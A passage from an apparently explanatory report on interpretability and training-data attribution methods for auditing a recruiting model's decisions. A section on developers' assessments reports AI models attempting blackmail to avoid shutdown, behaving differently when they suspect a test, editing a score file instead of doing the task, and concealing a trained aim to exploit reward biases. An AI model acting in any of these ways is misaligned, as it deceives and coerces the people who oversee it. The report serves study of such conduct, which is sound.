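ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W*<sub>e</sub> and *W*<sub>d</sub> are tables of weights, and *b*<sub>e</sub> and *b*<sub>d</sub> are lists of constants. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction, which developers usually hold at a length of 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

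$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The result is a list of unlabeled directions, or features. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or another language model then writes a label such as "career break". The label is a guess, which researchers can check by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected.

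Features can also fail to match the concepts people have in mind. A single "career break" feature in a small autoencoder may split into separate features for parental leave, illness and unemployment in a larger one. Nobody can say which size gives the right set of concepts.

Absorption is a more serious problem for an audit. Suppose "career break" and "maternity" are separate directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Representing a maternity gap with both features adds 2λ to the second term of the loss. A single merged feature with a strength of √2 represents the same activations and adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the general "career break" feature stays at zero for maternity gaps. An auditor who searched for "career break" would find it active for most applicants with gaps but not for new mothers, and might wrongly conclude that their gaps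 had no effect on the model.

Features also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B reappeared when they retrained it from a different random start. Before relying on a feature, a provider should therefore check that it reappears in a second training run. Barez and colleagues also list dead features, which never activate, and near-duplicates as known faults.

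### Attribution graphs trace a route to the answer

A feature shows that a recurring pattern is active, but not how the model gets from that pattern to an answer. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace such routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. Their method has six steps:

1. Train transcoders, which stand in for the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder receives that part's input and predicts its output, using features that are mostly zero.
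2. Run one prompt through the original model and record how its attention layers moved information between tokens. Keep these attention weights fixed.
3. Add a correction wherever the transcoders' predictions are wrong, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution is the first feature's strength times the weight that connects the two.
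5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output, then group and label the rest by hand.
6. Change the grouped features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then both contribute to "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

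If the graph is right, changing the state should change the capital. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers made the change in the original model, not in the replacement model.

The same study traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a plausible explanation but does not match the computation they traced.

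Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. One reason is that the method fixes the attention weights, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Another is that the corrections carry part of the answer but have no labels. Different analysts may also group the same features differently.

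A recruiting prompt would probably be harder than most of theirs. It has 1,500 tokens, while the Dallas prompt has about ten, and the recommendation depends on a paragraph the model has just written. Orgad and colleagues note that much of this research studies how models predict a single token, while people use models to write many. A graph for "reject" might show how the sentence about the gap led to the recommendation, but the provider would need another graph to show what led to that sentence.

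### Turning activations into words

Some methods skip the labelling step and convert activations directly into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes a middle layer's activations and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores. The resulting list of words can show which concepts are active partway through the computation. The list is often unreadable for earlier layers because the model does not use the same directions for a concept at every depth.

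Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. This one records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of an earlier token *t* and a later or identical token *t*′:

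$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm function rescales the numbers, and *W*<sub>U</sub> turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt.

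When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model wrote only the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". To test whether the model used this step, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

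This study also reports a success rate, whereas the Dallas study describes a single case. Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

On Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate step took effect earlier than exchanging the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the two-step account over the alternative that the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that exchanging it changed the answer without any intermediate reasoning. Under that alternative, both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

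A further experiment suggests that only a small part of what a probe finds affects the model's answer. The researchers made a probe for each unspoken step and split its direction into a part that the lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the lens directions from changing in response.

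#### Present but unused, and used but absent

Two other experiments limit what an auditor can conclude from a reading. In the first, a word that appeared in the lens affected the model's output on some tasks but not on another. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model name the wrong language and choose Victor Hugo over Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

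In the second, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke the lines in about the right places, which requires keeping track of their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked how long the lines were. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that practised, automatic processing can bypass the representations the lens reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that when these representations were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

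Rejecting applicants with career gaps may well be automatic in this sense, because the model has learned from a lot of text about hiring. If the word "gap" appeared in the lens just before "reject", the provider would still have to suppress it and count the rejections to test whether it affected the decisions. A gap might also have affected a decision without appearing in the lens.

#### An outside replication

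Anthropic also published invited comments from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, worked with two students to repeat parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He accepts the central claim that models store intermediate steps in a form the lens can partly read.

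The detailed findings replicated less consistently. The tests on several languages and on typing errors replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the less interesting explanation remains possible for that model. He suspects his questions were too easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

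Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. He considers it more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Its advantage is that it needs little computing power. His team used 25 short prompts. For a model with 397 billion weights, four prompts and about an hour on eight high-end processors gave reasonable results. A software maker using an open-weight model could afford that.

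The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document the model reads, appears as two separate words. A readout of "gap", "experience" and "mother" would not show whether or how the model connected them. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some readouts at all, especially in the first third of the layers.

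#### Descriptions in full sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which can express relations between concepts. One language model receives a list of activations and describes it in plain text. A second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as an answer to a practical problem, which is that people still have to interpret the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

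The description is itself generated text, so the earlier worries about plausible explanations also apply to it. The reward depends on the rebuilt numbers and does not directly penalise false sentences. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this type can confabulate, or produce statements that have no basis in the activations.

A reader can compare the description with the prompt. If the description mentions dogs and the prompt is a recipe, the description is probably wrong. But this comparison can't confirm a statement about something the model never wrote, which is the kind of statement people want from the method. A tester could delete the statement and see whether the rebuilt activations get worse, then look for the same concept with a probe or the Jacobian lens, and then suppress the concept in the original model to see whether its output changes. The last test matters most because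 the first two could agree by detecting the same information even if the model doesn't use it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results from a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents equipped with the new autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is indirect evidence that the autoencoders are useful, but it does not measure how often their descriptions are true, because a tool can help an investigator find the right answer while producing many wrong statements.

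### Internal evidence in developers' assessments

Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of internal evidence in assessments of its own models. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported experiments that weakened the model's internal representations of being tested. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of these experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with the Jacobian lens. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs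 (7%).

An assessor who only counted outcomes would have recorded zero blackmail attempts and might have expected none in real use. The internal experiment shows that this result depended partly on signs that the situation was artificial. Without those signs, the model still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Nanda is less sure about the cause. Suppressing the directions may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs in which it did not mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 independent runs would be only about 2%.

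In other cases, the behaviour was already visible. In a scenario from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor gave the model invented search results, and the model left them out of its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests it had classified them as an attack. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading.

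In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The internal evidence adds less here because anyone who read the log could see that the values were false, but it does make an innocent mistake less likely. According to Noqta's news report *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in that audit and found signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so.

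Researchers have also tested the lens on a model whose hidden aim was already known. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found neither word when they applied the lens to a model without the hidden aim, or when they applied the logit lens to the model with it. Nanda finds this impressive but cautions that training a model on a narrow subject in this way can make it represent that subject all the time, so a naturally acquired aim might be harder to find.

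### The case against sparse autoencoders, and the replies

Sparse autoencoders have done less well in comparisons with simpler tools. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests to a model. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder features, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's output better than interpretability methods did.

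One reply is that these tests suit the simpler tools. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, which is enough to train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are meant for investigators who don't know what to look for. When Marks and colleagues invited teams to find their model's hidden aim, sparse autoencoders were among the tools that worked. But analysing the training data and questioning the model also worked, so the exercise does not show that autoencoders were necessary.

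Nanda still calls them useful, though limited and flawed. He expects them to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens does, but also many more unimportant ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also call the method a valuable tool and describe preliminary work on a new variant.

The negative results seem decisive against using an autoencoder for a question like the payroll applicant's, which is about one named fact. A provider that trained one to answer her would spend more and probably learn less than it would with a probe and an intervention. A regulator who wants to know what else influences the screening has a better reason to use an autoencoder, provided that someone then tests each suspicious feature by changing it.

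### Models built to be easier to read

All the methods described so far analyze a model after training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They forced most of the model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that the task did not need. This left a circuit, a small set of components and connections that could still do the task.

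One task was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers could follow every connection and check that deleting these few components ruined the model's performance on the task, while keeping only them preserved it. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

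Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models with the same ability. If an ordinary model could screen a CV for one cent, an equally capable sparse one would cost €1 to €10 per CV, and screening the 400 applications would cost €400 to €4,000 instead of €4. No sparse model that capable is on sale yet. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while even a small commercial language model has billions. They found that larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, and they had early results from connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one to explain parts of the ordinary model.

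Concept bottleneck models are a less demanding compromise for a narrow task. Orgad and colleagues describe them as models that pass their information through concepts people have defined in advance. Such a model used in recruiting might score each CV on payroll experience, qualifications and knowledge of specific systems, then apply a published formula to the scores. The applicant could see which score lowered her result.

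This design loses any relevant fact that doesn't fit one of the concepts, and it may only move the problem into the concept scores. If a language model scores payroll experience, it could give a lower score to someone with a gap, even though the formula doesn't include gaps. To check for this, the software maker would have to rerun the scoring with and without the gap, as it did for the original recommendation.

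### Choosing a method

A provider trying to settle a disputed rejection already knows which concept to look for, so the most sensible first step is a probe followed by an intervention. The more expressive methods make sense when the investigator doesn't know which concept to look for, or when an intervention has shown that a concept matters and the investigator needs to know how.

| Method | Access needed | Claim it supports | Main failure |
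|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | The activations contain this information | The model may not use the information |
| Causal intervention | The ability to change activations during a run | This representation affects this output | The change may disturb other information, or miss a second copy |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text, and the running model to test features | A pattern recurs and may correspond to a concept | Features split, absorb one another and change between training runs |
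| Attribution graph | Weights and trained transcoders | Part of the route from one prompt to one token, if interventions confirm it | It gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of prompts |
| Jacobian lens | Weights and gradients | The activations tend to make the model write these words | It misses automatic processing and concepts without a single-token name |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two further trained models | A hypothesis about what the activations represent | The description may contain invented details |
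| Weight-sparse model | Control of training from the start | A small circuit carries out a simple task | It needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing, and exists only at small sizes |
| Concept bottleneck | Control of the system's design | These named scores determined the result | The scores may carry hidden information |

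## Tracing an output to its training data

A test on the model's activations can show that the employment gap contributed to "reject", but not where the model learned to count gaps against people. To find that out, the provider has to look at the training data. It can check whether the words of the assessment occur in the data, whether a particular example influenced the assessment, or whether the assessment would have been different if the model had never seen that example. These checks can give different answers, because a sentence can occur in the data without any noticeable effect. An example can also influence an output that would have been the same without it, if the model learned the same thing from fifty other examples.

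### Searching the data for the model's words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages of a model's reply that occur word for word in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that also occurs in the training data, stays within one sentence and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual stretches. The tool multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
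3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their keywords match the prompt and the reply.

The largest OLMo model that the tool supports was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read for each reply. The developers therefore build a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The longest match for a phrase is always next to where the phrase itself would be in the index, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting point in the reply. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply.

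The tool requires access to all of the model's training data. Even then, a match does not prove that a document caused the output. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found ten documents with those words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from pages that word it differently. In another case, a line of arithmetic in the model's answer to a competition problem also appeared in its training data, but the model might have worked it out without that example. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

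The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing would have much the same effect on prose. The search could find stock phrases in the payroll applicant's assessment, but searching for the single word "reject" would be useless.

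### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions estimate how an output's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the output, so a lower loss means a more likely output.

Consider an invented model with a single parameter. Training has stopped where the average loss on the training examples is lowest, so its gradient there is zero. The calculation then has three steps:

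1. Give one example a small extra weight *e*. The gradient of that example's loss is 0.4, so the total gradient is now 0.4*e* instead of zero.
2. Find the new lowest point. The curvature of the training loss is 2, which means that the gradient rises by 2 for each unit the parameter moves. To bring the gradient back to zero, the parameter has to move by −0.4*e*/2, or −0.2*e*.
3. Work out the effect on the output. The gradient of the output's loss is 3, so the loss changes by about 3 × (−0.2*e*), or −0.6*e*.

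The extra weight lowers the loss, so this example makes the output more likely. With 1,000 training examples, each has a weight of 0.001 in the average. Removing this one corresponds to *e* = −0.001, which raises the output's loss by about 0.0006.

With many parameters, the gradients become lists of numbers and the curvature becomes a table *H*, called the Hessian:

$$\Delta L_{\text{output}} \approx -e\,\nabla L_{\text{output}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{example}}$$

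A layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, can have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which gives 2.4 million weights and a curvature table with about 5.6 trillion entries. A method called K-FAC replaces this table with two smaller ones that have about 10 million entries in total, and EK-FAC adds a correction to improve the approximation. TracIn doesn't use curvature. As Barez and colleagues explain, it multiplies the two gradients at several points saved during training and adds up the results.

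The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers of language models rarely train for that long. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with a similar table that always has an inverse. The estimate then instead describes a model that gives the example extra weight while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without the example would do.

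### Influence without shared words

The formula compares the effects of two texts on the model's parameters, so the texts need not share any words. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training examples include sentences about a singer's career and a film star's roles, each with a Chinese translation. They probably helped because they taught the model to translate, but nobody checked this by retraining the model without them.

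Retraining gives firmer evidence that a model can reproduce a fact without training on a sentence that states it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. It then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". For less common names, it also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The first model learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough. The second model lost 261 of these and retained the other 400 or so. The filter may have missed some sentences, but the second model probably also inferred facts from related text.

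The 261 lost facts make a good test because the removed sentences clearly mattered. But at most 26% of the ten sentences that the influence methods ranked highest for each fact mentioned both halves of it. With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. Someone asking why the model knows the capital of France would mostly get sentences that mention only Paris or only France.

The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the construction in question. Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

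### Retraining without the example

The direct way to test whether an output depended on a training example is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare. This takes a full training run for each example, and random variation between runs can hide the example's effect. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn in *f-INE* that the same example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. In an experiment on a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples until the results were averaged over many runs.

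Datamodels, another retraining method, remove many examples at once. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on the output, and fit a linear regression with one coefficient per training example. If the loss averages 2.3 without an example and 2.1 with it, and the subsets are otherwise balanced, the example's coefficient is about −0.2.

TRAK needs only a few trained models. It approximates each model's output as a linear function of its parameters and compresses the gradients with random projections. It then estimates each training example's effect from these compressed gradients and averages the estimates across the models.

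*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) is more exact. It fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the data, then calculates how the output depends, through every step of training, on the weight given to each training example. The result applies to one particular model, which is what someone contesting that model's output needs. But the method requires a pass back through the whole training run for each output, and sometimes changes to the training procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of outputs, though the language model in its tests has only 92 million parameters.

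### How well the estimates predict retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers use it to predict how removing different parts of the training data will affect an output, retrain the model without each part, and correlate the predicted and actual rankings. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 subsets that each keep half of the data. The table includes results from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which stores compressed gradients to trace later outputs quickly.

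| Method | Model | What the testers removed | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Random subsets | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| LoRIF | GPT-2 small | Random subsets | 0.34 | Li and colleagues |
| LoRIF | GPT-2 small, trained on 1,024 examples | Single examples, averaged over 50 pairs of runs | 0.40 | Li and colleagues |
| Earlier methods | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion parameters | A random 1% of the fine-tuning data | No better than guessing | Ilyas and Engstrom |
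| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | A random 1% of the fine-tuning data | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 may be good enough to choose documents for a person to read, but it is weak evidence that a particular document caused the output. EK-FAC needed 20 hours to trace 487 outputs, while LoRIF took less than five minutes but had to store 511 GiB of gradients for this small model. MAGIC's result is far better, but it is for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, not the original training on a vast collection of text.

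Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which they considered infeasible to retrain repeatedly. Instead, they trained each model for one more step on the examples LoRIF ranked highest and measured how much more likely the output became. The best scores were 0.99% for the smaller model and 0.39% for the larger one. This test can show that one method finds more helpful examples than another, but not what would have happened if the model had never seen them.

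A fact's sources are harder to find when many training documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one task, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the source documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

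Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. When the model already predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the token's gradient under the usual loss is a hundredth of its gradient under an alternative called negative log-odds. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Switching to the alternative loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

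They also tested the new loss by retraining a model on a separate set of real facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and by 8% with the usual one. Better methods can therefore find documents that matter as a group. But if fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as removing one of two mentions of the applicant's gap from her prompt may leave "reject" as likely as before.

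### Tracing a generated picture

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) notes that the training pictures that look most like an image generator's output are not necessarily the ones whose removal would change it. A search for similar pictures may therefore miss those that influenced the output. For instance, a picture in an artist's style may depend more on that artist's other work than on the one painting with the same subject.

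*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a group of training pictures, such as those in one artistic style, contributed to a generated picture. It alters the finished generator through machine unlearning, a further round of training meant to remove the group's effect. It then scores the generated picture under the original and altered generators, using a measure based on the picture's likelihood. The more the score falls after unlearning, the larger the group's estimated contribution.

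In tests on small photographs and on artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, this method identified the main contributing groups more reliably than similarity measures or gradient methods did. On the photographs, it was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. The results still depend on how complete the unlearning is, since any remaining trace of a style would make that style's contribution look too small.

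In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) train a second model to imitate a slower method's rankings. This model can trace an output to individual training pictures in milliseconds, fast enough for a service to run it on every picture it generates, but it loses some of the slower method's accuracy.

### What an outsider can do without the data

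A verbatim search requires the training text, and influence functions require the text and the model's weights. Retraining also requires the training code and enough computing power. Without the data, an outsider cannot run any of these methods in full. Someone could search the public web for a model's words, but the developer may not have used a page that matches, and if nothing matches, the source could still be in a private collection.

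Tracing an output requires access to the training data or a very close replica of it, so the kind of disclosure matters. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) has separate indicators for whether developers disclose the size, languages and subject areas of their data, whether a third party has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for others to replicate it. A public summary of the training data can suggest where to look, but nobody can search or retrain on documents it only describes.

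The employer and the software maker in the payroll case probably can't trace the rejection to the language model's original training data, but the software maker could check any data it added. Suppose it fine-tuned the model on 2,000 past assessments, 40 of which treated an employment gap as a drawback. It could repeat the fine-tuning several times without those 40 and run the applicant's CV through each new version. If the average probability of "reject" fell from 0.67 to about 0.35, the 40 assessments would be the likely source of the penalty for the gap, and the software maker could leave them out of the next version. If the probability hardly changed, the model probably learned the penalty from the provider's data or from less obvious examples among the other 1,960 assessments.

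## Testing whether an explanation would survive an audit

An employer that explains a rejection may later have to defend the explanation to a regulator or a court. An auditor can check, in this order, whether changing the named cause changes the output, whether the explanation holds on new inputs, whether a second competent analyst would reach the same explanation, and whether the person who receives it can act on it.

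### Changing the named cause

For the payroll applicant, the software maker has already done this by closing the employment gap, which lowered the probability of "reject" from 0.67 to 0.30. For a claim about the model's internals, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring both what the model loses without the named components and what those components can do alone:

$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{full}}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

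*M* is the score on the task. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 30% with a circuit switched off, and 72% with everything except the circuit switched off. The circuit's necessity is then 0.67 and its sufficiency is 0.80. The auditor should compare these figures with those for random sets of components of the same size. Barez and colleagues also measure specificity, the share of an intervention's total effect that is on the target behaviour. If weakening the model's representation of the gap lowered "reject" by 0.37 for the applicant but also changed it by 0.10 for people without a gap, the specificity would be 0.37/0.47, or about 0.79.

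To compute the sufficiency score, some analysts keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components active, while others keep only the connections that the method selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the first, looser test could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to ask which test produced a given score.

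### Trying the explanation on new inputs

An explanation can be right about the examples an analyst studied and wrong about others. One way to check is to reword the input without changing its meaning and measure the effect again. For a single input, the consistency score that Barez and colleagues propose is equal to

$$\frac{(\text{mean effect})^2}{\text{mean of the squared effects}}$$

If closing the gap lowers "reject" by 0.35 to 0.39 in five rewordings of the CV, the score is almost 1. If the five effects are 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the score is 0.57, so an explanation based on any one wording would be unreliable.

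A model may also use different computations for inputs that people put in the same category. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping examples that the model processes similarly, then looking for a circuit in each group. A recruiting model might likewise treat a gap for childcare differently from a gap for illness, so the software maker shouldn't test only one kind and report the result as if it covered all employment gaps.

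### Asking a second analyst

Two analysts using the same model and software must still each choose settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how this affects the statements a company might file with an authority.

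The study uses GPT-2 small and a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The software scores how much each of the model's 32,491 connections affects the answer and keeps the most important ones as the circuit. An analyst has to make seven choices:

- how to score the connections (seven options);
- what to put in place of a connection that is switched off, such as zero or an average value (seven);
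- how to alter the sentence, if the replacement comes from an altered sentence (four);
- how to measure whether the circuit still does the task (four);
- which threshold to use when deciding the circuit's size (three);
- which version of the prompts to use (two);
- which random sample of prompts to use (five).

All the options came from published implementations. One method of scoring connections crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

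Before the main run, Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. The main version states whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the total, followed by "late layers, sparse", with 28.5%. Two analysts could therefore file contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

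#### The flip rate and the filing rule

The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims:

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of analyses and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number that lead to claim *c*. Suppose ten analysts split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of these and disagree in the other 62, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 0.69.

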